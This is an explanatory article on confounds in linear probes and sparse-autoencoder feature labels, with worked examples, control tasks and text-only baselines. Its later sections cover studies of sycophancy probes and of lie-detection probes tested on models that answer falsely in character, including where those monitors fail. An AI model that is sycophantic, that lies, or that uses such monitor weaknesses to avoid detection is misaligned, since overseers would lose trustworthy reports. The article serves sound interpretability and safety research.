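# Confounds in probing and sparse-autoencoder explanations, and the controls that detect them

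## What are probes, sparse autoencoders and confounds?

Probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for interpreting the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the text from those numbers, such as whether an email is spam. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a property in advance. It splits the numbers into thousands of components, and a language model then writes a short description of each.

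Something else in the data, such as a format, a length or a source, is a confound if it always occurs with the property of interest. A probe or sparse-autoencoder component that tracks the confound then scores exactly as well as one that tracks the property, so a description of what it tracks can fit all the evidence and still be wrong.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes one vector per token, called the token's activation at that layer. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has 40 layers, and each activation is a list of 5,120 numbers.

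A linear probe gives each of these numbers a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold. For a text of $n$ tokens, a simple version takes the average over all of them:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j+b$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the activation of token $j$, $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. If $s$ is above the threshold, the probe classifies the property as present. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that the scores match the known answers for a set of example texts as closely as possible. The language model does not change.

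Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use this version as a baseline for more elaborate probes, which Google DeepMind has deployed in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Averaging over tokens can work poorly for long documents, where one harmful sentence barely moves the average, so some designs use the score of the highest-scoring token instead.

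Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, to sort emails into spam and ordinary mail. They tested the probes on emails held back from training, half of them spam, and on a separate set of text messages. The second test matters because a probe's score depends partly on the data used to train the probe, which is where confounds come in. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, lists this data as one of four things that affect the score, along with the probe, the model and the model's training data.

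### AUROC

Choosing the threshold is a separate decision. A lower threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate mail. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

Suppose a probe gives three spam emails the scores 5, 3 and 2, and gives two ordinary emails the scores 4 and 1. There are six ways to pair a spam email with an ordinary one. The 5 beats both ordinary emails, while the 3 and the 2 beat only the 1. That makes four wins out of six, an AUROC of 0.67. (A tie counts as half a win.)

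A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is inverted, and reversing the sign of every score turns 0.2 into 0.8. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore still shows that the score is related to something connected with the property, but in the wrong direction. AUROC also works for a single SAE component, since the component gives every text a number.

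### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that the researcher has defined beforehand and had texts annotated for, which Belinkov counts among the method's limits. Reading the model's individual neurons would avoid this problem, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from a possible explanation, the hypothesis that a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations and that it fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

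An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of feature values, most of them zero:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

This is a weighted sum plus a constant, just as in a probe, except that ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

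$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

Each feature has its own direction $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ adds up these directions in proportion to the feature values. Training looks for the weights that make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}\|_2$$

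The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which every nonzero feature increases, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each feature value by the length of its direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match. Other versions, including the one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), penalise the plain sum of the feature values.

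A simplified case shows how the penalty produces zeros. Suppose a single feature has a direction of length 1, and the activation (after subtracting the constant) lies along that direction with length $c$. The loss is then $(c-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f=c-\lambda/2$ if $c$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, and at $f=0$ otherwise. With $\lambda=2$, a component of length 5 gets the value 4, and a component of length 0.8 gets the value 0. A value of zero is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing from the text. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps the $K$ largest values for each token, which also discards weaker values.

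Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations from few active features. Neither term of the loss refers to meaning, but researchers hope the features will turn out to be concepts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features from concepts. A feature is one of the numbers in the list the SAE produces from an activation, while a concept is a quality, put into words, that a text may or may not have. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given feature matches a single concept.

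### How a feature gets its label

The label is the verbal explanation of a feature, usually produced in three steps. First, researchers run many texts through the model and the SAE and note where the feature fires, meaning where its value is above zero. Next, they show a language model some passages on which the feature fires and some on which it does not, and ask what the first group has in common. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses ten random passages of each kind. The resulting label is typically a phrase such as "mentions of dogs". Finally, to check the label, a language model marks which other texts contain the concept, using only the label as a guide, and researchers measure how well its marks agree with the real feature values.

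In one variant of the check, Templeton and colleagues took passages on which a feature fired and had a model grade them from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). This grade measures whether the concept is present when the feature fires, but not whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present.

All of this describes a feature by its input. A label can also describe how the model's output changes when someone changes the feature, and *From Input to Output* (2026) treats the link between the two descriptions as something to test for each feature. Most labels in use are based on input. They summarise the texts in which a feature fires, so they reflect whatever those texts happen to share.

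### Explaining data instead of a model

Researchers first built SAEs to explain the model whose activations they decompose. More recently, they have also used SAEs to analyze text. Data-centric interpretability is the study of models through their outputs and training texts, and SAE features can be used as ready-made tags for those texts. The researcher passes each text, regardless of who or what wrote it, through one fixed model, called the reader model, and records which features fire.

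Jiang and colleagues run texts through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and apply an SAE with 65,536 features to its fiftieth layer. For each text, they record the highest value each feature reaches on any token. By comparing how often features fire on different models' answers, they found that xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. The 2026 paper *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to agents in training. It passes transcripts of their actions through Google's Gemma 3 and looks for features that become more or less common during training.

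This kind of work explains a dataset. The result about Grok-4 concerns its answers as Llama processes them, and no one examined Grok-4's own activations. The label "clarifies ambiguities" has to be true of the texts, but it doesn't have to describe anything inside Grok-4 or even anything Llama does with the information.

### Confounds and chance findings

Suppose a researcher wants to find an SAE feature for difficult questions. The positive texts are hard exam questions with numbered options, and the negative texts are easy questions from chats with an assistant, without numbered options. One SAE feature fires on numbered options, so it ranks every exam text above every chat text and gets an AUROC of 1. A language model given the passages where the feature fires labels it "difficult questions", because those passages all contain hard questions.

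Adding hard chat questions and easy quiz questions to the test data would reveal the mistake, since easy quizzes have numbered options too. On an equal mix of all four kinds of text, the option detector's AUROC drops to 0.5. On just hard chat questions and easy quiz questions, it drops to 0, because only the easy questions have options. A real difficulty detector would keep an AUROC of 1 on all of these datasets.

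A cue is a surface property of text, such as a word, a length or a format like numbered options. It becomes a confound when it accompanies the concept in the data and can produce the same result without the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of "wait", which is frequent in written-out reasoning and rarer elsewhere, so a feature that responds to the word can be mistaken for one that responds to reasoning.

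*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case similar to the invented one. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions, 250 from each of three benchmarks meant to call for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning respectively (abduction is the search for the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 told the three types apart with 100% accuracy. But each benchmark had its own subject matter and style, and one offered two answer options while the others offered four. When the researchers subtracted from the activations everything they could predict from benchmark, option count and response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that format explains the entire separation.

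That claim is stronger than the test supports. Benchmark and reasoning type coincide exactly in these data, so subtracting the effect of benchmark also removes any effect of reasoning type. Accuracy would have collapsed even if the model did represent types of reasoning. It is safer to conclude that no probe trained on these 750 questions can show whether it detects reasoning type or benchmark.

A confound differs from a chance finding and needs a different remedy. Chance findings can arise, for example, when an SAE with 65,536 features is tested on only eight positive and eight negative texts. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight of the sixteen texts score highest, so a feature unrelated to the distinction has a 1 in 12,870 chance of ranking all eight positives on top (ignoring ties). Among 65,536 such features, about five would do so by luck, and their success would vanish on sixteen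 new texts.

The option detector would separate new exams from new chats as well as it did the old ones, because the association is real and only the interpretation is wrong. Significance tests therefore don't protect against this error. Sahoo and colleagues shuffled the answers 5,000 times to obtain a null distribution, the range of scores that appears when the relation is deliberately broken. Their probe scored well above that range, with a p-value below 0.0002, which rules out chance but not a confound.

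### Four claims that a finding may make

"This is a feature for difficult questions" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another. The same four claims can be made about probes.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature goes with the concept in this dataset. | On fresh texts from the same sources, the feature ranks positives no better than chance. |
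| Generality | It still does so when the cues change. | Its AUROC falls to 0.5 once hard and easy questions come equally often with numbered options. |
| Origin | The model's training produced it. | The same method finds an equally good feature in a copy of the network with random weights. |
| Use | The model's behaviour depends on it. | Changing the feature inside the model affects the behaviour no more than an equally large change in a random direction. |

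An ordinary AUROC is evidence only of association. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the same is true of a label that correctly predicts where a feature will fire. They draw on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranks questions by the evidence they need: whether two things occur together, what happens to one if somebody changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case had things been different. Evidence that answers one kind of question is not enough to answer the next. For example, activations may predict that a model will refuse a request because some other concept in an earlier layer drives both the activations and the refusal.

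A probe can fail to generalise even when all the data is labelled correctly. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, although the kind of request they were trained to detect was the same.

The comparison with random weights comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study whose uncorrected statistics showed apparent activity in a dead salmon. The comparison is necessary because even an untrained network preserves much of the information in its input, and a probe can detect it. A feature may therefore satisfy the association and generality criteria without reflecting anything the model learned.

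Probes are least able to support the claim that readers are most likely to assume, which is that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov stresses that a probe's success doesn't show this, because researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. Sahoo and colleagues pushed activations from one reasoning type towards another while the model was answering, then repeated the push with the same size in 20 random directions. Their p-value of 0.286 means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the one under test.

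Not every finding needs all four of association, generality, origin and use. A company that wants to filter spam doesn't need origin or use, as long as generality holds for the mail it will receive. Descriptions of datasets don't need them either, because origin and use concern the reader model, which such descriptions aren't meant to explain. Their validity depends only on association and generality.

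## Does an accurate probe show that the model represents the concept?

High accuracy by itself shows only that a classifier can predict the concept from the activations, at least on texts similar to its training examples. Part of that accuracy may come from memorising those examples, or the probe may rely on a cue that accompanies the concept. Researchers check for memorisation by training the probe on arbitrary labels, and they check for cues by training a second classifier on the text alone. If the cue and the concept always occur together, neither check can show which one the probe relies on.

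### Control tasks

In the late 2010s, researchers mostly used probes to look for grammar in language models. A typical task was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Probes did very well at this, but many words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe can score highly by identifying each word and assigning its usual tag.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn like this. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. No grammar predicts these tags. The probe can score well only by working out which word an activation belongs to and memorising that word's tag. The test sentences are new, but most of their words also occur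 in the training sentences, so the memorised tags carry over. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. They compared a linear probe with a multilayer probe, whose 1,000 extra units between input and output let it learn more complicated rules. They also tested both probes on a randomly weighted network that took ELMo's context-free word vectors as input.

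| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy (%) | Linear probe: selectivity | Multilayer probe: accuracy (%) | Multilayer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

On ELMo's layer 1, the two probes tag words almost equally well. On random tags, however, the linear probe scores 71.2% and the multilayer probe 92.8%. The multilayer probe's success is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

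Selectivity also reverses the ranking of the two layers. Layer 2 has higher selectivity than layer 1, although its accuracy is lower and barely beats that of a random network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the original word vectors, and that probes there take advantage of this.

Control tasks are designed to detect probes that memorise individual words, but a probe can take other shortcuts. The multilayer probe often tagged words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, apparently because they end in "s". A spelling cue like this works even for words the probe has never encountered. Like real grammar, it doesn't help predict the random tags in a control task. A probe that relies on spelling can therefore still have high selectivity.

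### Effort, information and the choice of probe

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it is to extract the tags from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% without compression, which takes $\log_2 45\approx 5.5$ bits per tag because there are 45 possible tags. Both then train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of $p$, sending that tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%. They retrain the probe on all the tags sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has every tag.

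If the tags follow a simple rule, the probe learns it early and the remaining tags take few bits to send. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The message lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the context-free word vectors, the probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), yet the random tags still needed a longer message, 302 kilobits against 173.

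Description length hardly changes with the size of the probe, so researchers don't have to search for a suitable size. But it doesn't protect against confounds. Numbered options in exam questions follow a very simple rule, so a probe that detected them would also have a short description length.

Information theory also gives rise to a more basic objection. Call the text $X$, the activations $H$ and the label $Z$, and let $I$ be mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. Since the model computes $H$ from $X$,

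$$I(Z;H)\le I(Z;X)$$

The activations are computed from the text, so they can't contain any information about the label that the text lacks. The amount of information they contain about the label therefore can't distinguish a model that has computed a sentence's grammar from one that only stores the words.

Pimentel and colleagues, who took this information-theoretic view of probing in 2020, also rejected the preference for simple probes. According to Belinkov, they argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That is right for measuring information, but people who say that a model represents a concept usually mean that the model has made the concept easy to extract, and a simple probe tests that better.

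Control tasks also don't isolate the probe's contribution. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. If the score depended only on the probe's ability to memorise, it should have been the same on both. But a multilayer probe scored 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the random copy, and a linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%.

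They also tried a method without a separate probe, training a string of artificial tokens to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. Its accuracy fell from 74.5% on the trained model to 7.7% on a random network, close to the 6.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. Of the three methods, it learned the least from the random network, yet it had the lowest selectivity on the trained model. So a high control score may mean that the probe is good at memorising, or that the activations make words easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already depended on the second explanation, since the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags at layer 1 and 65.2% at layer 2.

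### What shuffled labels miss

Control tasks suit properties of words, because the same words recur. Whole texts rarely repeat, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control task for them. Researchers often shuffle the training labels among the texts instead, then train a new probe and test it on held-out texts.

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) used this control in a study of emotions. They collected 4,000 short descriptions of personal situations, 400 for each of ten emotions such as afraid, furious and grateful, and ran them through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They averaged each text's activations over all tokens, then trained linear probes on 3,200 of the texts and tested them on the other 800.

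| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out texts (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe with shuffled training labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the token embeddings, before the first layer | 54.5 |
| Word counts, without any activations | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The shuffled labels show that the 63.6% accuracy isn't due to chance but, like Sahoo and colleagues' 5,000 shuffles, they can't rule out a confound. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything in the text, so neither the word "thankful" nor gratitude itself still predicts the label "grateful". Even a probe that only detected emotion words would therefore drop to about 10%.

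The word counts are more informative. Their predictions are 44.6 points more accurate than guessing, and the probe on layer 11 adds another 9 points, or about 72 more correct answers on the 800 texts. Some descriptions nearly name their emotion ("I'm so thankful"), while others only imply it ("Passing of my mother").

It is no coincidence that the embedding probe scores almost the same as the word counts. Before the first layer, every token $v$ has a fixed vector $\mathbf{e}_v$ that doesn't depend on context. If $v$ occurs $c_v$ times in a text of $n$ tokens, a linear probe on the average gives the score

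$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_v c_v\mathbf{e}_v+b=\sum_v\frac{c_v}{n}\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}_v\right)+b$$

The embedding probe computes a weighted sum of token frequencies, so it is a word-count classifier in another form. The extra 9 points must come from what the model does between the embeddings and layer 11, which is some evidence that the model combines words into something more useful for telling emotions apart. The benefit varies between pairs of emotions. The layer 11 probe beat word counts by 10.5 points at telling furious from grateful. At telling afraid from terrified, it scored 60.3% and word counts scored 61.4%, so nothing suggests that the probe uses more than vocabulary for that pair.

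### Text-only baselines

The word-count classifier in the emotion study is an example of a text-only baseline. Building one takes four steps:

1. Take the same texts, the same labels and the same division into training and test data as for the probe.
2. Turn each text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. A common method, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the text by a weight. In a simple version, the weight is $\log(N/n_w)$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of 0, and a word that occurs in 10 texts out of 1,000 gets 4.6.
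3. Train a linear classifier on these lists.
4. Compare its score with the probe's on the same test texts.

A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is, so it makes sense to try several. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes meant to detect harmful requests in four open models with baselines that used single words, word pairs, strings of three to five characters, or text length. The probes were trained on XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. On types of prompt held back from training, the probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93. The best baseline, which used character strings, reached 0.73, and length alone reached 0.51.

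Tsatsos then applied the same classifiers to OR-Bench, a prompt set by other authors with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes' scores dropped to between 0.67 and 0.84, while the baseline scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts, 29–42% of the harmless ones that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which Tsatsos cites, found worse results for probes that detect malicious requests. Classifiers based on word counts did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

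A probe sometimes does much better than a text baseline. The probe in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) predicts when a safety classifier's verdict will depart from its operator's policy. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probe caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. Text features caught between 7% and 56%, trailing the probe by at least 21.6 points in every combination. The label here depends on a particular network's mistakes, which are hard to predict from the words without running that network.

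Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of truth, is closer to the other extreme. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) constructed conversations in which the assistant corrects a false claim or declines to endorse an opinion, the user objects, and the assistant either gives in or stands firm. They trained probes to predict the outcome from the activations at the end of the conversation, and word-count classifiers to predict it from the assistant's last reply.

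| Model | Kind of sycophancy | Probe AUROC | Word-count AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Word counts do so well because the replies are formulaic. In one example Gemma gives in with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and in another it stands firm with "Okay, I understand you disagree." Baez and colleagues infer from the remaining gap that the activations, especially Llama's, contain some structure that the text lacks. The inequality above rules this out. The gap shows only that word counts miss something, and they came from the last reply alone, while the activations reflect the whole conversation. Word counts for the whole conversation, or a classifier that uses word order, might close the gap.

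The same weakness affects their main result, that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy similarly and Llama represents them differently. A probe trained on factual sycophancy scored 0.91 on opinions in Gemma but only 0.61 in Llama. They also found a difference between the models when they altered the activations directly. Still, the transfer scores could reflect phrasing if Llama uses different words when it gives in on facts than when it gives in on opinions. Testing each word-count classifier on the other kind of sycophancy would help settle this, but they report word-count scores only within each kind.

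### When cue and concept disagree

A strong keyword baseline shows that the data contains a cue for the concept, but the probe may or may not use that cue. Suppose the cue and the concept agree in 95% of texts. A perfect detector of the cue then has an accuracy of 95%, and so does a detector of the concept that makes random mistakes on 5% of texts. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two detectors, but accuracy on the texts where cue and concept disagree does, because the cue detector gets all of those wrong and the concept detector still gets about 95% right.

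A probe that beats a weak baseline may still be detecting a cue instead of the concept. Tsatsos's probes clearly beat word counts on XSTest, but they then flagged harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Sounding dangerous is also a cue, one that is too subtle for a word count but easier to detect from the activations.

The test data must include cases where the cue and the concept don't occur together. Testing a probe for lying requires lies without the usual signs of lying, and testing a probe for whether a model recognises a test requires tests and real requests in the same format. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, built such data for requests to AI assistants. Their probes predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained the probes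 on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 ordinary ones. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer to one of these three questions, and kept 220 that passed a check by another model. One of these mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the number it asks for is already in the request.

| Classifier | All three correct, ordinary requests (%) | All three correct, misleading requests (%) |
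|---|---|---|
| Probes on four open models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |
| Single words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and character strings | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings from a separate model | 84.1 | 37.3 |

The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points to 20–24, which is good evidence that they use something beyond the cues these baselines detect. But the probes' own scores also fell by more than 30 points, and some of that loss may have nothing to do with misleading words. The probes on Llama-3.1-8B were right on the targeted question for 79.1% of the misleading requests but right on all three questions for only 60.5%. For about 41 of the 220 requests, they were wrong only on one or both of the other questions, which the wording was not designed to confuse. The requests were probably unfamiliar in other ways too. Part of the drop is a general failure to handle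 new kinds of text, and the test doesn't measure how much.

Researchers can also remove the cue from existing data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained word-count classifiers for four concepts relevant to chatbot moderation. They then removed every test text that contained any of the 50 most predictive words for the concept. In a separate test, they chose positive and negative texts with similar vocabulary. They compared the classifiers with probes transferred from one Qwen model to a smaller one without any labelled examples. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for word counts, followed by the AUROC for the transferred probe.

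| Concept | Standard test | Without the 50 words | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 / 0.951 | 0.751 / 0.969 | 0.706 / 0.852 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 / 0.966 | 0.702 / 0.944 | 0.831 / 0.969 |
| Moderation | 0.867 / 0.836 | 0.784 / 0.907 | 0.725 / 0.767 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 / 0.934 | no positive texts left | 0.828 / 0.778 |

Removing the 50 words that word counts relied on most was bound to lower their scores, so the probe's scores are more informative. For toxicity and sentiment, they hardly change without those words, so the probe doesn't need them. But for toxicity, the probe loses 10 points when the vocabulary is similar, which suggests that it benefits from other words.

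For jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules), however, every jailbreak in the test data contained at least one of the 50 words, so removing examples with those words left no jailbreaks to detect. Even with similar vocabulary, word counts did better than the transferred probe. A probe on the original Qwen model reached 0.974 on the standard test, but word counts reached 0.98. The probe may still detect jailbreaks as such, but this dataset can't show whether it would catch one without those words. Testing that would require new jailbreaks that avoid them.

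## What do lie-detection probes track?

Researchers train lie-detection probes to tell from a model's activations whether the model has said something it believes to be false. Many also respond to other properties, such as whether an answer follows the instructions. True answers usually follow the instructions, so truthfulness and instruction-following are hard to tell apart in ordinary data.

Text-only baselines don't reveal this problem. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that wording alone predicts truth little better than chance in most datasets of true and false statements. In one test, word-based classifiers trained on statements about cities scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, where published probes had reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99. But the answer "Yes" can be what one prompt asks for and the opposite of what another asks for. Word counts can't detect a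 cue like this, because it depends on how the answer relates to its context.

### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who hold false beliefs. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. A short system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) names the persona without telling the model what to answer. Each persona comes with about 100 yes/no questions that it would answer incorrectly.

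Three models answered every question twice, once as "a helpful assistant" and once as the persona. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant says it was real, and the conspiracy theorist describes a secret Hollywood set. Filtering left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses.

Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They kept only questions on which the default belief is correct. The flat-earther's denials therefore count as lies under this definition.

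We can learn little from scores on these responses, because the system prompt alone predicts the label. True answers always follow the assistant prompt, and false answers always follow a persona prompt. A probe that detected only the word "flat-earther" in the prompt would reach an AUROC of 1, regardless of the answer. Several of the eight probes have the same flaw in their training data, where the model is told to be honest in one system prompt and dishonest in another.

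Placing both answers under the persona prompt removes this confound. The flat-earther prompt then precedes both the sentence that the Earth is round and the sentence that it is flat, so a probe that detects only the prompt scores 0.5. This change also reverses how truth relates to likelihood and to instruction-following. In the original responses, the true answer was the more likely one in 83% of pairs. Under the persona prompt, the true answer is out of character, so the model is less likely to produce it, and it violates the instruction to be a flat-earther.

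### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets to find out which cues the probes use. In each, the true answer lacks a property that true answers normally have.

| Property | Example | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | In 16 rounds of a quiz, only false answers have earned points. Round 17 asks whether 11 is a prime number. | Yes | No |
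| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to disagree with her. | 42 | 13 |
| Compliance | The model must give the value of 7 + 6 in square brackets. | (13) | [11] |

In the likelihood set, the model always assigned the false answer a higher probability. In the compliance set, some prompts specify round brackets instead, so bracket shape alone doesn't indicate which answer is true.

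The eight probes are all linear and differ mainly in their training data. One comes from *Did you lie?*, in which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ask the model that question after it answers and apply the probe to its "yes" or "no". The table below gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It has nine rows for earlier probes because one appears both in its original form and in a version adapted to chat.

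| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Persona prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
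| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Repaired probe (see below) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

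The probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest falls from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers share the persona prompt. Averaged over the personas, it then ranks the true answer above the false one in only 44% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. The same probe scores 0.819 when both answers follow the assistant prompt, so the 0.862 did not come entirely from the system prompt. The probe does respond to the answer, but how it responds depends on the prompt.

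This is clearer with the "Did you lie?" probe, which has an AUROC of 0.991 under the assistant prompt and 0.328 on the same pairs of answers under the persona prompts. Changing the prompt alone reverses most of the rankings. The probes also don't fail on every answer the model didn't write in that context. The assistant-prompt version contains such answers too, and seven of the nine earlier probes score higher on it.

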